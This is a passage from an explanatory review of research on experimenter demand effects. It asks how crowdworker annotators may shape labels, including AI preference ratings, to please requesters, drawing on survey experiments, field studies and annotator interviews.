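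The bonus had no detectable effect on participants from Qualtrics, a survey company. In those samples, the effect of democracy was 8 points without information and 9 with the bonus. The other three experiments on Qualtrics showed no clear change either. But the Qualtrics participants were much less likely than those on Mechanical Turk to pick out the hypothesis after reading it, even when money depended on it. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that survey participants are largely unable to help the researcher. That fits the Qualtrics samples better than the Mechanical Turk sample, where participants seem to have been able to help but needed an incentive.

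### Small pushes and large samples

Even a small demand effect may change a study's conclusions. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* by imagining a dishonest researcher who uses cues to manufacture a result. They recruited 236 students from a university laboratory's pool, 756 people from Mechanical Turk and 732 from Prolific. Each participant made eight decisions. One group read in the instructions that they would "do us a favor" by taking a higher action than they normally would, a second group read the same about a lower action, and a third read neither.

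In one pair of decisions, participants chose how much to give to a food bank. In the student sample, the food bank received an average of $17.54 when the researchers matched each donation dollar for dollar and $8.92 when they didn't. A researcher who wanted to hide this effect could ask for low donations with matching and high donations without it. When Winichakul and colleagues compared the groups given those requests, the difference shrank to $6.20 but was still clear. They also tried to erase two familiar findings about gambles, that people overvalue small chances of winning and that they ask more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. The cues did not remove or reverse any of these findings in any of the three samples.

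The exception was a test for an effect that earlier research with the same method had not found. Participants chose how much money to put off for a week in return for 20% interest, once when the earlier payment was due that day and once when it was due the next day. People who are especially impatient about money they could have today would put off less in the first case. The students showed no such effect, putting off $7.88 in the first case and $8.05 in the second, and their difference remained statistically insignificant with opposite cues. In both online samples, however, opposite cues produced a statistically significant difference, which is a false positive.

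Part of the reason is sample size. Each student group had about 80 people and each online group about 250. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups is about 1.3 standard errors with 80 people in each, and about 2.2 with 250. Researchers usually treat a gap of more than 2 standard errors as statistically significant. Collecting more answers reduces random error but not a bias that participants share, so even a weak bias can look like a real pattern in a large dataset.

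Asking participants for a favor changed their answers much less in Winichakul and colleagues' study than in de Quidt and colleagues' 2018 study, although the wording was similar. On Mechanical Turk, the request for higher actions raised answers by 0.15 standard deviations and the request for lower ones reduced them by 0.08, a gap of 0.23 compared with 0.6 in the earlier study. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the people on the site had changed by late 2020, that the designs differed, or that screening had improved. Their request was also vaguer. A participant asked to "take a higher action" has to work out what counts as higher, unlike one asked to "give more to the other participant."

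### Participants who knew and did nothing

The studies so far leave open whether participants ignored the cue or never took it in. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, distinguished these possibilities by measuring both belief and behavior in each experiment. They recruited 2,252 people from Prolific, all with approval rates above 99% and more than 500 completed tasks. In each experiment, about 250 people received a cue in one direction, 250 received a cue in the other and 250 received no cue.

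The first experiment repeated the sharing game with de Quidt and colleagues' weak cue. Among people who read that the researchers expected higher giving, 57% later said the hypothesis was that people would send a large share, compared with 14% of those without a cue and 7% of those who read the opposite. But the three groups gave 35, 32 and 31 cents respectively, and neither cued group differed significantly from the group without a cue.

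In the second experiment, participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases to develop medicines that will save more animals later, and decided whether to quit. After a cue that the researchers expected people to quit, 85% named that as the hypothesis, compared with 61% without a cue and 32% after the opposite cue. The shares who chose to quit were 58%, 55% and 53%, respectively.

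The third experiment was designed so that only a wish to please could change the answers. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, saw images flashed for 16 milliseconds, and rated their warmth again. Depending on the group, the researchers said the images were designed to raise warmth, lower it or leave it unchanged, though such brief images almost certainly have no effect. Average warmth changed by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale in every group.

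Woodley and colleagues predicted demand effects of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations and set out to test a method for reducing them, but found none. By pooling the three experiments, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

Woodley and colleagues' results nearly match those of de Quidt and colleagues, though the two groups interpret them differently. Woodley and colleagues compared each cue with no cue, and their pooled estimates were 0.07 standard deviations upwards and 0.05 downwards. Together, these give a gap of 0.12 between people who read "more" and people who read "less", against 0.13 in de Quidt and colleagues' 2018 paper. De Quidt and colleagues described a modest effect, while Woodley and colleagues reported no evidence of one. The table uses this gap to compare the experiments that measured average answers.

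| Study | Participants | What the researchers said | Gap between "more" and "less" (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodley and colleagues | Prolific | What they expected or intended | 0.12 |
| de Quidt and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | What they expected | 0.13 |
| Winichakul and colleagues | Prolific | What would do them a favor | 0.20 |
| Winichakul and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | What would do them a favor | 0.23 |
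| de Quidt and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | What would do them a favor | about 0.6 |

Even the vet experiment does not rule out some requester-pleasing. Opposite cues moved belief about the hypothesis by 53 percentage points and the decision to quit by 5, which suggests that roughly one in ten of the people whose beliefs changed also changed their answer. Given the sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

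### The average and the spread

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies. The average effect is 0.21 standard deviations in the direction of the hypothesis, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. Most participants were students tested in person, and Woodley and colleagues note that the effects were smaller online.

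The spread of effects matters more than the small average, because the effect in any particular setting may not be small. The meta-analysis gives a prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new study would probably fall, from −0.46 (a moderate shift away from the hypothesis) to 0.89 (a large shift towards it). If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis, and about a fifth exceed 0.5 standard deviations in its favour. Woodley and colleagues cite one study in which people who often played violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link the two. Unlike those players, who had a reason to resist, annotators may have a reason to comply.

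Reviewing the evidence so far, the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the potential impact of demand is "limited", that good design is normally enough to deal with it, and that bounding works well when doubts remain. They had concluded the same in *Experimenter Demand Effects*, a handbook chapter submitted in December 2024, so their view doesn't depend on the Prolific experiments that Woodley and colleagues published in 2026. Each of them worked on either the 2018 study or the one by Winichakul and colleagues, so they are partly reviewing their own work. But their conclusion is a fair reading of the results for the kind of research they have in mind, where participants help only if they are trying to confirm someone's hypothesis.

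### From a hypothesis to a label

Pleasing the requester is easier for an annotator than confirming a hypothesis is for an experimental participant. A participant in the rally experiment sees one version of one article. To help the researchers, she has to imagine the other version, realise that they will compare the two, and work out whether people who saw her version should be more tolerant or less. Mummolo and Peterson cite this difficulty as one reason to expect few demand effects in surveys. An annotator only has to guess which answer to a single item the requester would like, and instructions, examples and gold questions may help her.

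Survey experiments are also better protected than labels against participants' wish to please, because researchers subtract one group's answers from another's. Suppose that 40% of people would honestly call a tweet hateful if it contained a certain insult, and 20% if it didn't. If the wish to please adds 10 points in both cases, the researcher sees 50% and 30%, and still correctly reports that the insult makes a difference of 20 points. A requester who collects the same answers as labels gets too many hateful labels. Mummolo and Peterson's test would miss this shift, since it measures only changes in the difference. The experiments in the table would detect it, so they are the better guide to annotation.

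Their results look larger when expressed as labels. Woodley and colleagues put yes-or-no answers on the same scale as their other results by dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by about 1.81, a standard formula that also works in reverse. If half of a group of annotators would honestly choose response B, a push of 0.13 standard deviations towards B raises its share to about 56%. A push of 0.2, the largest consistent with Woodley and colleagues' data, raises it to 59%, and a push of 0.6 raises it to 75%. An effect of 0.2, which psychologists call small, could therefore change nine labels in a hundred, all in the same direction.

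Requesters mostly can't use the "good design" that reassures economists. Researchers keep participants from guessing the hypothesis by using neutral wording and showing each person only one version of the task, whereas a requester writes instructions so that annotators will know what she wants. De Quidt and colleagues acknowledge that when an experimenter stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, people's response to what they think the authority wants may be part of what the researcher is trying to measure. That reasoning fits labelling by a fixed definition, but not a task that asks for the annotator's own preference.

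Annotators may also be less sure of their answers than these participants were. Woodley and colleagues point out that people probably had settled views about generosity, animal suffering and politics, and that answers on more ambiguous tasks might be easier to influence. Such uncertainty corresponds to a small k in the model, and none of the experiments in the table was designed to test that case.

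The effect of money is harder to assess. A participant who obliged the researchers by giving away more of her dollar lost that money, while an annotator who obliges a requester protects her pay, which suggests that annotators should be easier to influence. But when de Quidt and colleagues had some people divide an imaginary dollar, so that obliging cost them nothing, the cues worked no better. In the key-pressing task, though, the strong cue changed unpaid people's behavior about three and a half times as much as paid people's. All these stakes were tiny, so we can't tell from these results how people behave when they risk an approval rate that took months to build.

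Mummolo and Peterson's bonus is the strongest reason to think these studies are relevant to annotation. Those participants knew what the researchers hoped to find and that they would earn 25 cents for an answer that supported it, which is close to an annotator's position. The money had a clear effect in only one of the three surveys that offered it, and even there, a small minority simply giving the paid answer would be enough to produce the whole change. Most of these participants seem not to have done so, which counts against the claim that annotators simply give whatever answer pays.

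Inattention partly explains why money failed in the two Qualtrics surveys, where many participants hadn't absorbed the hypothesis. An annotator who read her instructions that carelessly would have trouble pleasing the requester, but she would also fail gold questions and attention checks and stop getting work. The annotators who remain are more like the Mechanical Turk participants, who did respond to the bonus. Those participants stood to lose only the bonus, since their ordinary pay didn't depend on supporting the theory. An annotator can lose much more from a rejection.

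The survey participants may also have resisted because they wanted to answer honestly. Someone who says she would bomb a dictatorship only because a researcher offered her a quarter knows that she is misreporting her opinion. An annotator who sees matching the requester's taste as part of the job has much less reason to refuse, so a reward that most survey participants turned down might be enough to change her label.

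## Experiments on rating and labelling tasks

The experiments that told participants a hypothesis mostly had them state opinions or divide money. Annotators often judge which of two things is better, and sometimes they know who made each one. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) tested how people choose when one of the two belongs to the person asking, and found much larger effects than the online studies did.

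### Judging the interviewer's own work

Over five weeks in 2011, two interviewers in Bangalore, India, showed 450 men a 21-second music video on each of two identical smartphones. They asked which video looked better, or whether the two looked the same. For 200 of the men, both phones played the same file, but the interviewer said that one phone "uses my new player" and asked for an honest opinion.

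Fifty-six men correctly answered that the videos looked the same. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Dell and colleagues randomised which video came first, so the order can't explain the difference.

Among the men who saw a difference, the split of 103 to 41 implies a gap of about 1.0 standard deviations between calling one phone hers and calling the other hers. The largest average gap in the online experiments was about 0.6 standard deviations.

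Money can't have had much to do with it. Some of the men were students, who received only thanks. The others were auto rickshaw drivers, and the interviewers offered them a gift worth about $1, which many refused.

Dell and colleagues chose students and drivers because the two groups differed in status. The students attended an elite graduate institute and so resembled the two interviewers, who were also graduate students. The drivers earned between $5 and $10 a day. One interviewer was a white foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month. The other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the drivers' language.

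In a second experiment, with the other 250 men, the interviewer's video was visibly worse, with about a twenty-eighth as many pixels and half the frame rate. Some of these men heard no claim about either phone, which showed how people judged the two videos without a cue. Each cell in the table covers 50 men and lists how many preferred the interviewer's video, how many preferred the other, and how many saw no difference. Where she claimed neither phone, the first number is for the worse video.

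| Participants | Interviewer | Identical videos | Interviewer's video worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 / 7 / 8 | 27 / 19 / 4 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 / 9 / 22 | 18 / 29 / 3 |
| Drivers | Claimed neither video | not tested | 4 / 38 / 8 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 38 / 2 |
| Students | Local | 24 / 14 / 12 | not tested |
| Students | Claimed neither video | not tested | 1 / 47 / 2 |

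Only 8% of drivers chose the worse video when nobody claimed it, compared with 36% when the local interviewer said it was hers and 54% when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. The rise from 4 drivers with no claim to 27 with the foreign interviewer's claim could not be due to chance, although the 27 to 19 preference for her worse video over the better one could be.

The effect of status is less certain. With identical videos, the drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's video by 5 to 1 and the local interviewer's by about 2 to 1, but that difference could be due to chance. With the worse video, the difference was only just statistically significant. The local interviewer also translated for the foreign interviewer, so the foreign interviewer's drivers faced two people instead of one. Dell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the extra bias came from that.

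Another problem is that the drivers, who had less experience of sophisticated technology, may have been less sure than the students of what they saw. Without any claim, 47 of 50 students picked the sharper video, but only 38 of 50 drivers did. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, people with weaker views move further for the same cue, so the drivers might have been easier to influence even if they had felt no difference in rank.

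### Did they believe it?

The interviewers also asked the men why they preferred one video. A student who had watched the same file twice praised the interviewer's "better frame rate" and suggested that her player would be great with a little more work. A driver complained that the colours on the other phone were too light. One participant said he had given his honest opinion, "so please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one". Dell and colleagues conclude that the men seemed to believe the interviewer's video was better and weren't just telling her so.

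If that is right, most of this was a demand effect without requester-pleasing, because the men's own judgment had changed. But the comments are weak evidence for it, because every participant had to answer "Why?", and a man who had picked the interviewer's video out of politeness would have needed to invent a reason too. Choices of the worse video are also harder to accept as sincere. People can easily imagine a small difference between two identical videos, but 10 of the 50 students chose a blurred, jerky video that almost no student preferred when nobody claimed it, and some of them had probably noticed that it was worse.

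This distinction affects which remedies work. Assuring a polite annotator that nobody will hold her answer against her may free her to give her real opinion, but it won't help if her real opinion has already shifted. Hiding who made each version should work in both cases.

### From the roadside to the screen

An online annotator doesn't have to disappoint the requester face to face, and may know nothing about the requester's age, nationality or education. If the requester also hides which of two AI responses came from its own new model, the annotator lacks the cue that Dell and colleagues used.

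The Bangalore experiment differs from the online ones in several other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap in results to physical presence. The interviewer told the men that one version was her own work, and each man judged only one pair of videos, on a subject about which he probably had no settled views. But the men had no approval rate to protect, so in that respect they had less reason than online workers to please the person asking.

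Online annotators cannot observe the requester, so they have to learn about the requester from the task itself, including its questions, attention checks, payment rules and any suggested answers. Researchers have varied each of these.

### What a trick question teaches

People who notice an attention check learn that someone is watching how they answer. One common version asks which sports you play, but a sentence buried in the instructions says to ignore the list, click "other" and type "I read the instructions".

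The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz suspected that trick-question checks change how people think afterwards. *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions* (Wadley, 2015) describes their two experiments. In each, half the participants completed the check before a reasoning test and the other half completed it after.

The first experiment used problems with a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100. People who had already seen the check scored higher. The second experiment used probability problems, and people who saw the check first again gave more correct answers. Hauser thought they were thinking harder than usual to avoid being tricked again.

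If an attention check makes participants think more carefully, their answers may become less typical of how people normally respond. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) point out in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* that a check can't influence people who never notice it. Any change therefore occurs among the careful participants, whose answers researchers keep.

Kung and colleagues looked for such a change in a 24-item questionnaire about helpfulness and conscientiousness at work, and found none in two studies with 816 people. Participants who saw checks rated themselves 0.14 standard deviations higher in one study and 0.05 higher in the other, and both differences could be chance. However, each study had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so both could have missed a bias as large as those in most of the online hypothesis experiments.

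Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, ran larger tests with about 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk. They tested whether an instructional manipulation check would strengthen or weaken documented quirks of survey answering, such as choosing the first option on a list. Nine of the quirks appeared when the check came last. Putting the check first changed only one of these, which concerned how important people thought television was in their leisure time.

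So checks seem to change answers to problems that look like traps more than answers to ordinary questions. Some AI responses, such as a fluent proof with a mistake in the middle, resemble the widget problem, and an annotator who has just seen a check may read them more suspiciously. There is less reason to expect a check to change which of two poems she prefers.

The quirks may be more relevant to annotators than the checks. Hauser and colleagues asked people whether they favoured a "Data Sharing Act" that didn't exist. Of those who had just answered a question about Google giving users control over their data, 46.5% were in favour, compared with 9.1% of those who had just answered one about the government collecting private emails in bulk. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale used above, roughly nine times the effect of announcing a hypothesis in de Quidt and colleagues'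 experiments.

These people probably weren't trying to please anyone. They had to decide what the act was, and assumed that the researcher had put related questions together. But nobody could have had an opinion about this act beforehand, so the result shows how much a small cue can affect people's answers when they have no existing view. The hypothesis experiments didn't test that case.

Answer options can be cues too. Hauser and colleagues asked people how many hours of television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to .5 hour" to "more than 4.5 hours", and 3.4% of them reported watching more than 4.5 hours. Another group's options ran from "up to 4.5 hours" to "more than 8.5", and 19.6% of them reported watching more than 4.5 hours. People apparently take the middle of a list to be normal and place themselves in relation to it. This supports one possible explanation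 for why hate speech labels became more common in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study when five of the six options were kinds of hate speech.

People who had just passed an attention check still used the surrounding questions to interpret the imaginary law. Hauser and colleagues had thought that the check, a trick question, might break this habit by teaching people that the researcher doesn't always mean what a question seems to ask. More than 90% of the participants passed, which is usual on Mechanical Turk, and Hauser and colleagues attribute such high rates to pay and reputation ratings. The incentives that make annotators read carefully probably also make them notice cues.

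### Accepting a suggested label

Some requesters give annotators an answer and ask them to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people on Prolific, who checked greenhouse gas emission figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

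Everyone checked the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Beck and colleagues scored people on the other seven, which included four errors.

Of the three things Beck and colleagues varied, only the requirement to correct rejected suggestions affected how readily people accepted them. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others just clicked "incorrect". Those who had to type let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer suggestions that were right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

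A few seconds of extra work on one answer was therefore enough to make people choose it less often. They could do this without any idea of what the requester wanted, so it wasn't requester-pleasing, but it could look the same in a dataset. For example, if a developer asks annotators to justify their choice only when they call a response harmful, some may label harmful responses harmless to avoid writing the justification.

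People who saw errors in all of the first three suggestions weren't noticeably more suspicious of the next seven than people who saw none. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged each table separately, or may have already held opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change.

The third variation, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants on top of a £1.95 fee, had no meaningful effect either. The bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, so it may have been too small to matter. Another possible reason is that some participants misunderstood the reporting rules, which a bonus wouldn't fix. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules. Participants may also have been trying hard already, since even a flat fee depends on the requester accepting the work.

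Participants' attitudes mattered more than the money. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The simplest explanation is that they trusted the suggestions, but Beck and colleagues didn't assign people their attitudes, so something else about them could explain the result.

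The study can't show how much the suggestions influenced people overall, because nobody did the task without them. The suggestions also came from an unnamed AI rather than the requester, and an annotator might find it easier to mark one of those as wrong than to tell a company that its own system had made a mistake.

### Payment for thinking about other people's answers

Beck and colleagues rewarded accuracy and saw no improvement. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) asked people on Mechanical Turk to classify the content of a website, and compared a range of social and financial incentives. Most had weak effects on quality, but accuracy rose when the instructions asked people to think about how their peers would respond and financial rewards depended on their peers' responses.

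One such scheme was Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT devised to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right one. Each annotator gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the annotators will give each answer. If a share x of them give answer k, and the average prediction for k was y, then everyone who answered k receives

ln(x / y)

The average is a geometric mean. The score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate prediction. If she predicted a share p for each answer and the actual share was x, she receives the sum of x × ln(p / x) over all the answers. This sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so she has no reason to distort her prediction.

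To see why the first score rewards honesty, suppose annotators are choosing between responses A and B, and everyone knows that either 40% or 10% of annotators prefer A, with both cases equally likely. An annotator who prefers A can treat her own preference as evidence. People like her are four times as common in the 40% case, so she now gives that case an 80% chance. She predicts that 34% of annotators will choose A, while someone who prefers B predicts 22%. If everyone else is honest, these are the possible scores.

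| Share who like A | Average prediction for A | Score for answering A | Score for answering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 0.424 | −0.196 |
| 10% | 23% | −0.832 | 0.160 |

With an 80% chance of the first row, she can expect to gain about 0.17 by answering A and lose about 0.12 by answering B. Majority scoring would favour B in both rows, but here she does better by admitting that she likes A, the less popular option. Someone who likes B also does better by saying so.

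The result depends on three assumptions: that there are many annotators, that they start from similar beliefs, and that each expects the others to be honest. The last is the most vulnerable to requester-pleasing. If an annotator who prefers A thinks the others will answer B because the requester seems to want it, she can no longer use her own preference to predict how many people will answer A, and the argument for answering honestly no longer holds.

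It's also doubtful that many annotators would follow this reasoning. Thinking about other people's answers may have helped Shaw and colleagues' participants for a simpler reason. Whether a website contains a certain kind of content is a question of fact, so the best way to predict what other people will find there is to look at it carefully, which is much the same work as finding the right answer.

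On a question of taste, an annotator who wonders which of two poems her peers will prefer may think about what people generally like instead of rereading the poems, and then give that as her own preference. Researchers have no answer key for her taste, so they can't detect the substitution. The gain in accuracy that Shaw and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that the scheme made people more careful, but it doesn't show that the scheme would make them more honest about what they like.

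The same ambiguity affects rewards for agreeing with an expert. In a 2011 experiment by Harris, people on Mechanical Turk rated how well job applications fitted a job description, on a scale from 1 to 5. Harris rewarded some of them for agreeing with an experienced human resources specialist and penalised others for disagreeing. Both made ratings more accurate, and rewards worked best. But accuracy was measured by closeness to the specialist's opinion, so some people may only have got better at guessing that opinion.

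### Predicting the majority

Sometimes a requester wants annotators to set their own opinions aside. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju studied the labelling of biased statements, a task in which annotators' politics can easily affect their labels. They compared people's opinions on particular topics with the labels they gave to statements about those topics. In a 2019 follow-up, they asked some annotators to give the label they thought most other annotators would choose, and the labels became more consistent.

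Asking annotators to predict the majority answer probably improves bias detection, because a requester who wants to know whether a sentence about abortion is slanted has little use for the annotator's own views on abortion. In preference rating, the requester is paying for the annotator's own view, and the same instruction would remove it. If 30% of annotators prefer response A and everyone reports honestly, two annotators picked at random agree 58% of the time. If everyone instead correctly predicts the majority preference, they always agree, and the data no longer show that 30% prefer A.

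None of these experiments tests requester-pleasing directly. A direct test would have annotators compare AI responses on which people honestly differ, tell separate groups that the requester favours different responses, and vary whether answers can be rejected for not matching the requester's preference. Dell and colleagues made the favoured answer obvious but attached no penalty to the other one, while Beck and colleagues attached money to a question that had a correct answer.

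## What crowdworkers say about how they choose a label

Several research teams have asked annotators how they decide on a label. Many annotators said they put the requester's wishes above their own opinions, but most of these remarks concern written rules, and only a few describe guessing what a requester would like.

### Nine annotators on video calls

Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine annotators, identified as P-1 to P-9, and paid each $15 for a video call of about 45 minutes. The annotators talked about their past work, then shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled hatred of women in tweets relating to seven public figures. The researchers report that all nine used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money.

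P-4, a woman in her forties, had been on the site for less than a year. She said requesters aren't looking for her opinion: "They have a set of guidelines, and they want their data in those buckets." Requesters had rejected her work after giving her too little guidance, so when instructions lack detail she usually writes to ask for more. But she also said she took the job seriously and didn't want to "screw up someone's data set", so fear of losing money wasn't her only reason for following the rules.

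P-9, a younger man, considered hate speech too vague a category and thinly disguised censorship, but he labelled it anyway. Being subjective was "a big no-no" for him because many requesters refuse to pay for whole batches on subjective grounds. "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to," he said, adding that he would then take his money and leave.

P-8 follows requesters' definitions even when she disagrees with them. She copies the instructions into a notebook, because an annotator who ignores them may have work rejected or get no more from that requester. But she also said that some things are "worth planting your feet in the ground for", even if it gets her into trouble. She wanted her labels to teach moderation systems to allow people some leeway.

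P-6, a man in his sixties, was the clearest exception. After more than four years on the site, he felt he had "a bit of power in the system" and could take his own stance. This fits the idea that a rejection matters less to someone with a long record, but P-8 had also been there for more than four years and still kept her notebook. P-6 also said he leaves tasks that conflict with his values, so a requester whose definition he disliked might never learn that he objected.

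P-6 and P-8 both appealed to what the requester was paying for. P-8 thought requesters should get whatever they want, since it's their money, while P-6 thought his experience was "part of what you're paying for". Only someone who takes P-6's view has reason to feel dishonest about giving a label he doesn't believe.

The annotators also disagreed about what to do when a requester gives no definition. P-1 takes this as permission to use his own idea of hate speech, while P-4 is uncomfortable without one. She said past tasks had "conditioned" her to assume that true hate speech includes a call to violence, or is at least worse than politically incorrect. So she may apply one requester's rule to another requester's tweets, and the second requester would have no way of knowing.

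Some labels barely reflected the annotator's settled views. P-3 said that on a day when the whole world seemed too sensitive to him, he might choose "not hate speech" for that reason alone.

### Firm principles and agreement with experts

The 109 people in the labelling half of the study also answered questionnaires about their morals, personality and attitudes to women. One scale, moral integrity, measures how much people want their actions to match their principles. Annotators who scored higher on it agreed less with the researchers' gold labels. The rank correlation was −0.607, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly opposite rankings.

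Hettiachchi and colleagues use their interviews to explain this. They argue that annotators have to suppress their own values to follow the instructions and label as experts would, which would be harder for people who insist on acting by their principles. If so, the questionnaire detected the same conflict that P-8 described.

The correlation alone doesn't show this, and other results in the study fit the explanation poorly. The same questionnaire has a second scale, moral self, which measures how closely people identify with moral values. Annotators who scored higher on it agreed more with the gold labels, with a correlation of 0.384. Also, annotators had detailed definitions only in the second round, so if obeying instructions forced them to suppress their values, the correlation with moral integrity should have been much weaker in the first. It was −0.480 in the first round and −0.551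 in the second.

A simpler explanation is that people with high moral integrity scores called more tweets hateful (the correlation was 0.567). Nearly two-thirds of the tweets were harmless according to the gold labels, so anyone who used the hateful labels freely was bound to disagree with the researchers often. By the study's published counts, someone who marked every tweet as harmless would have matched the gold labels 64% of the time in the first round, the same as the average annotator, and 65% of the time in the second, when the average annotator matched them 59% of the time.

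Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that people with strict principles may have called more tweets hateful because they refused to set their values aside. These people may also have a lower threshold for what counts as hatred, and have answered honestly without feeling any conflict with the instructions.

Annotators can also match the gold labels without suppressing their own views. In the first round, left-leaning annotators matched them 70% of the time, compared with 63% for right-leaning annotators and 58% for those in the centre. The left-leaning annotators may have seen the tweets as the researchers did. Agreeable people and conscientious people also matched the gold labels more often. The result for agreeable people may reflect requester-pleasing, but both groups may only have read more carefully. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because none of the nine interviewees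 was among the 109.

### Companies that label for clients

Annotators on Mechanical Turk work alone, but others work for companies that sell labels to clients. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two such companies in 2019 and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, paid refugees and migrants from the Middle East per picture.

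At both companies, the client made the final decision. Elisabeth, who reviewed labels in Buenos Aires, said that questions went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality analysts and finally the client. On an earlier project, she had been sure her interpretation was right until the client told the team that it was all wrong, and she concluded that "I had been wrong all along". People at several companies told Miceli and colleagues, in various ways, that quality meant doing what the client expects.

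A large local company in Buenos Aires, testing several labelling firms before choosing one, asked each to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station. Annotators at one firm had no instructions, so they had to invent the categories. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and were soon asking whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Nati, a quality analyst, explained how the team decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

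This is the most explicit description of guessing in any of the interviews, but it isn't a clear example of requester-pleasing. Whether an SUV counts as a car depends on what the client wants the count for, so the team wasn't giving up a better answer of its own to please the client. Nati was also a quality analyst, not an annotator, and her job included finding things to measure that would persuade the client to buy more hours.

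The annotators in Buenos Aires had a steady wage, so a client who disliked a label couldn't refuse to pay the person who chose it. They deferred to the client anyway. Their company could have lost the contract, but Miceli and colleagues also attribute the deference to the annotators' belief that clients knew best, because clients understood the product and had sometimes collected the images themselves. So people may defer to a requester even without the threat of a rejection.

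In Sofia, a client wanted annotators to sort faces from personal photographs by sex, age and ethnicity. The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican, with no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came from. None of the annotators had brought a question to Ali, the project manager, and he seemed puzzled when the researchers kept asking how anyone could tell such things from a picture. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on the skin around someone's eyes to show that she was old.

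Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients impose their categories on annotators, who come to see those categories as natural. Their evidence that clients impose categories is strong, since the client wrote the list of labels and the annotators used it. But the annotators mostly said that the labels were self-evident, and Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the labels usually seemed to match what the annotators saw, so few annotators reported a private judgment that the client could have overridden.

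The annotators in Sofia may have had objections they couldn't express. Most spoke limited English, some answered through a colleague who translated, and the researchers had to simplify their questions. An intern at the company thought its staff lacked the vocabulary to explain to the refugees the problems with categories like race. She also suspected that clients preferred a supplier that "doesn't ask too many questions".

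### What annotators do about rejection

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) contains the largest collection of annotators' own words about rejection. It analyses 1,092 comments that 391 Mechanical Turk annotators in the United States wrote about the site's terms of use. Rejection came up in 437 of them (40%), partly because two of the eight discussion topics were about rejected work. On the other six topics, the share was 18%.

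The annotators accepted that requesters should reject careless or dishonest work. They objected to rejections that seemed arbitrary, and requesters could reject work without giving a reason. One annotator entered the code from the end of a survey and was told it was an old code. Another lost pay for skipping a translation section that the survey didn't contain. Others suspected requesters of inventing faults, such as bad grammar or too few words, to get work for free.

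None of the rejections McInnis and colleagues quote was for an opinion the requester disliked. P-9's worry about "subjective criteria" comes closer, but he gave no example. These comments show that annotators feared rejection, but not that they feared it for holding the wrong view.

Most of the annotators' precautions affected which tasks they took, not how they answered. They avoided unfamiliar requesters, looked up reviews on outside sites and chose short tasks with clear standards. Crowdworkers quoted in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) similarly said they might avoid studies that run over several sessions, because each session gives the requester another chance to reject them. When annotators did change their work, they focused on things a requester could measure. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum.

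Annotators who avoid vague tasks rarely have to guess what a requester wants. But requests for personal opinions are almost inherently vague, because the requester can't say in advance what a good answer is. Cautious annotators may skip these tasks, leaving the requester with people who worry less about rejection or feel confident of guessing right.

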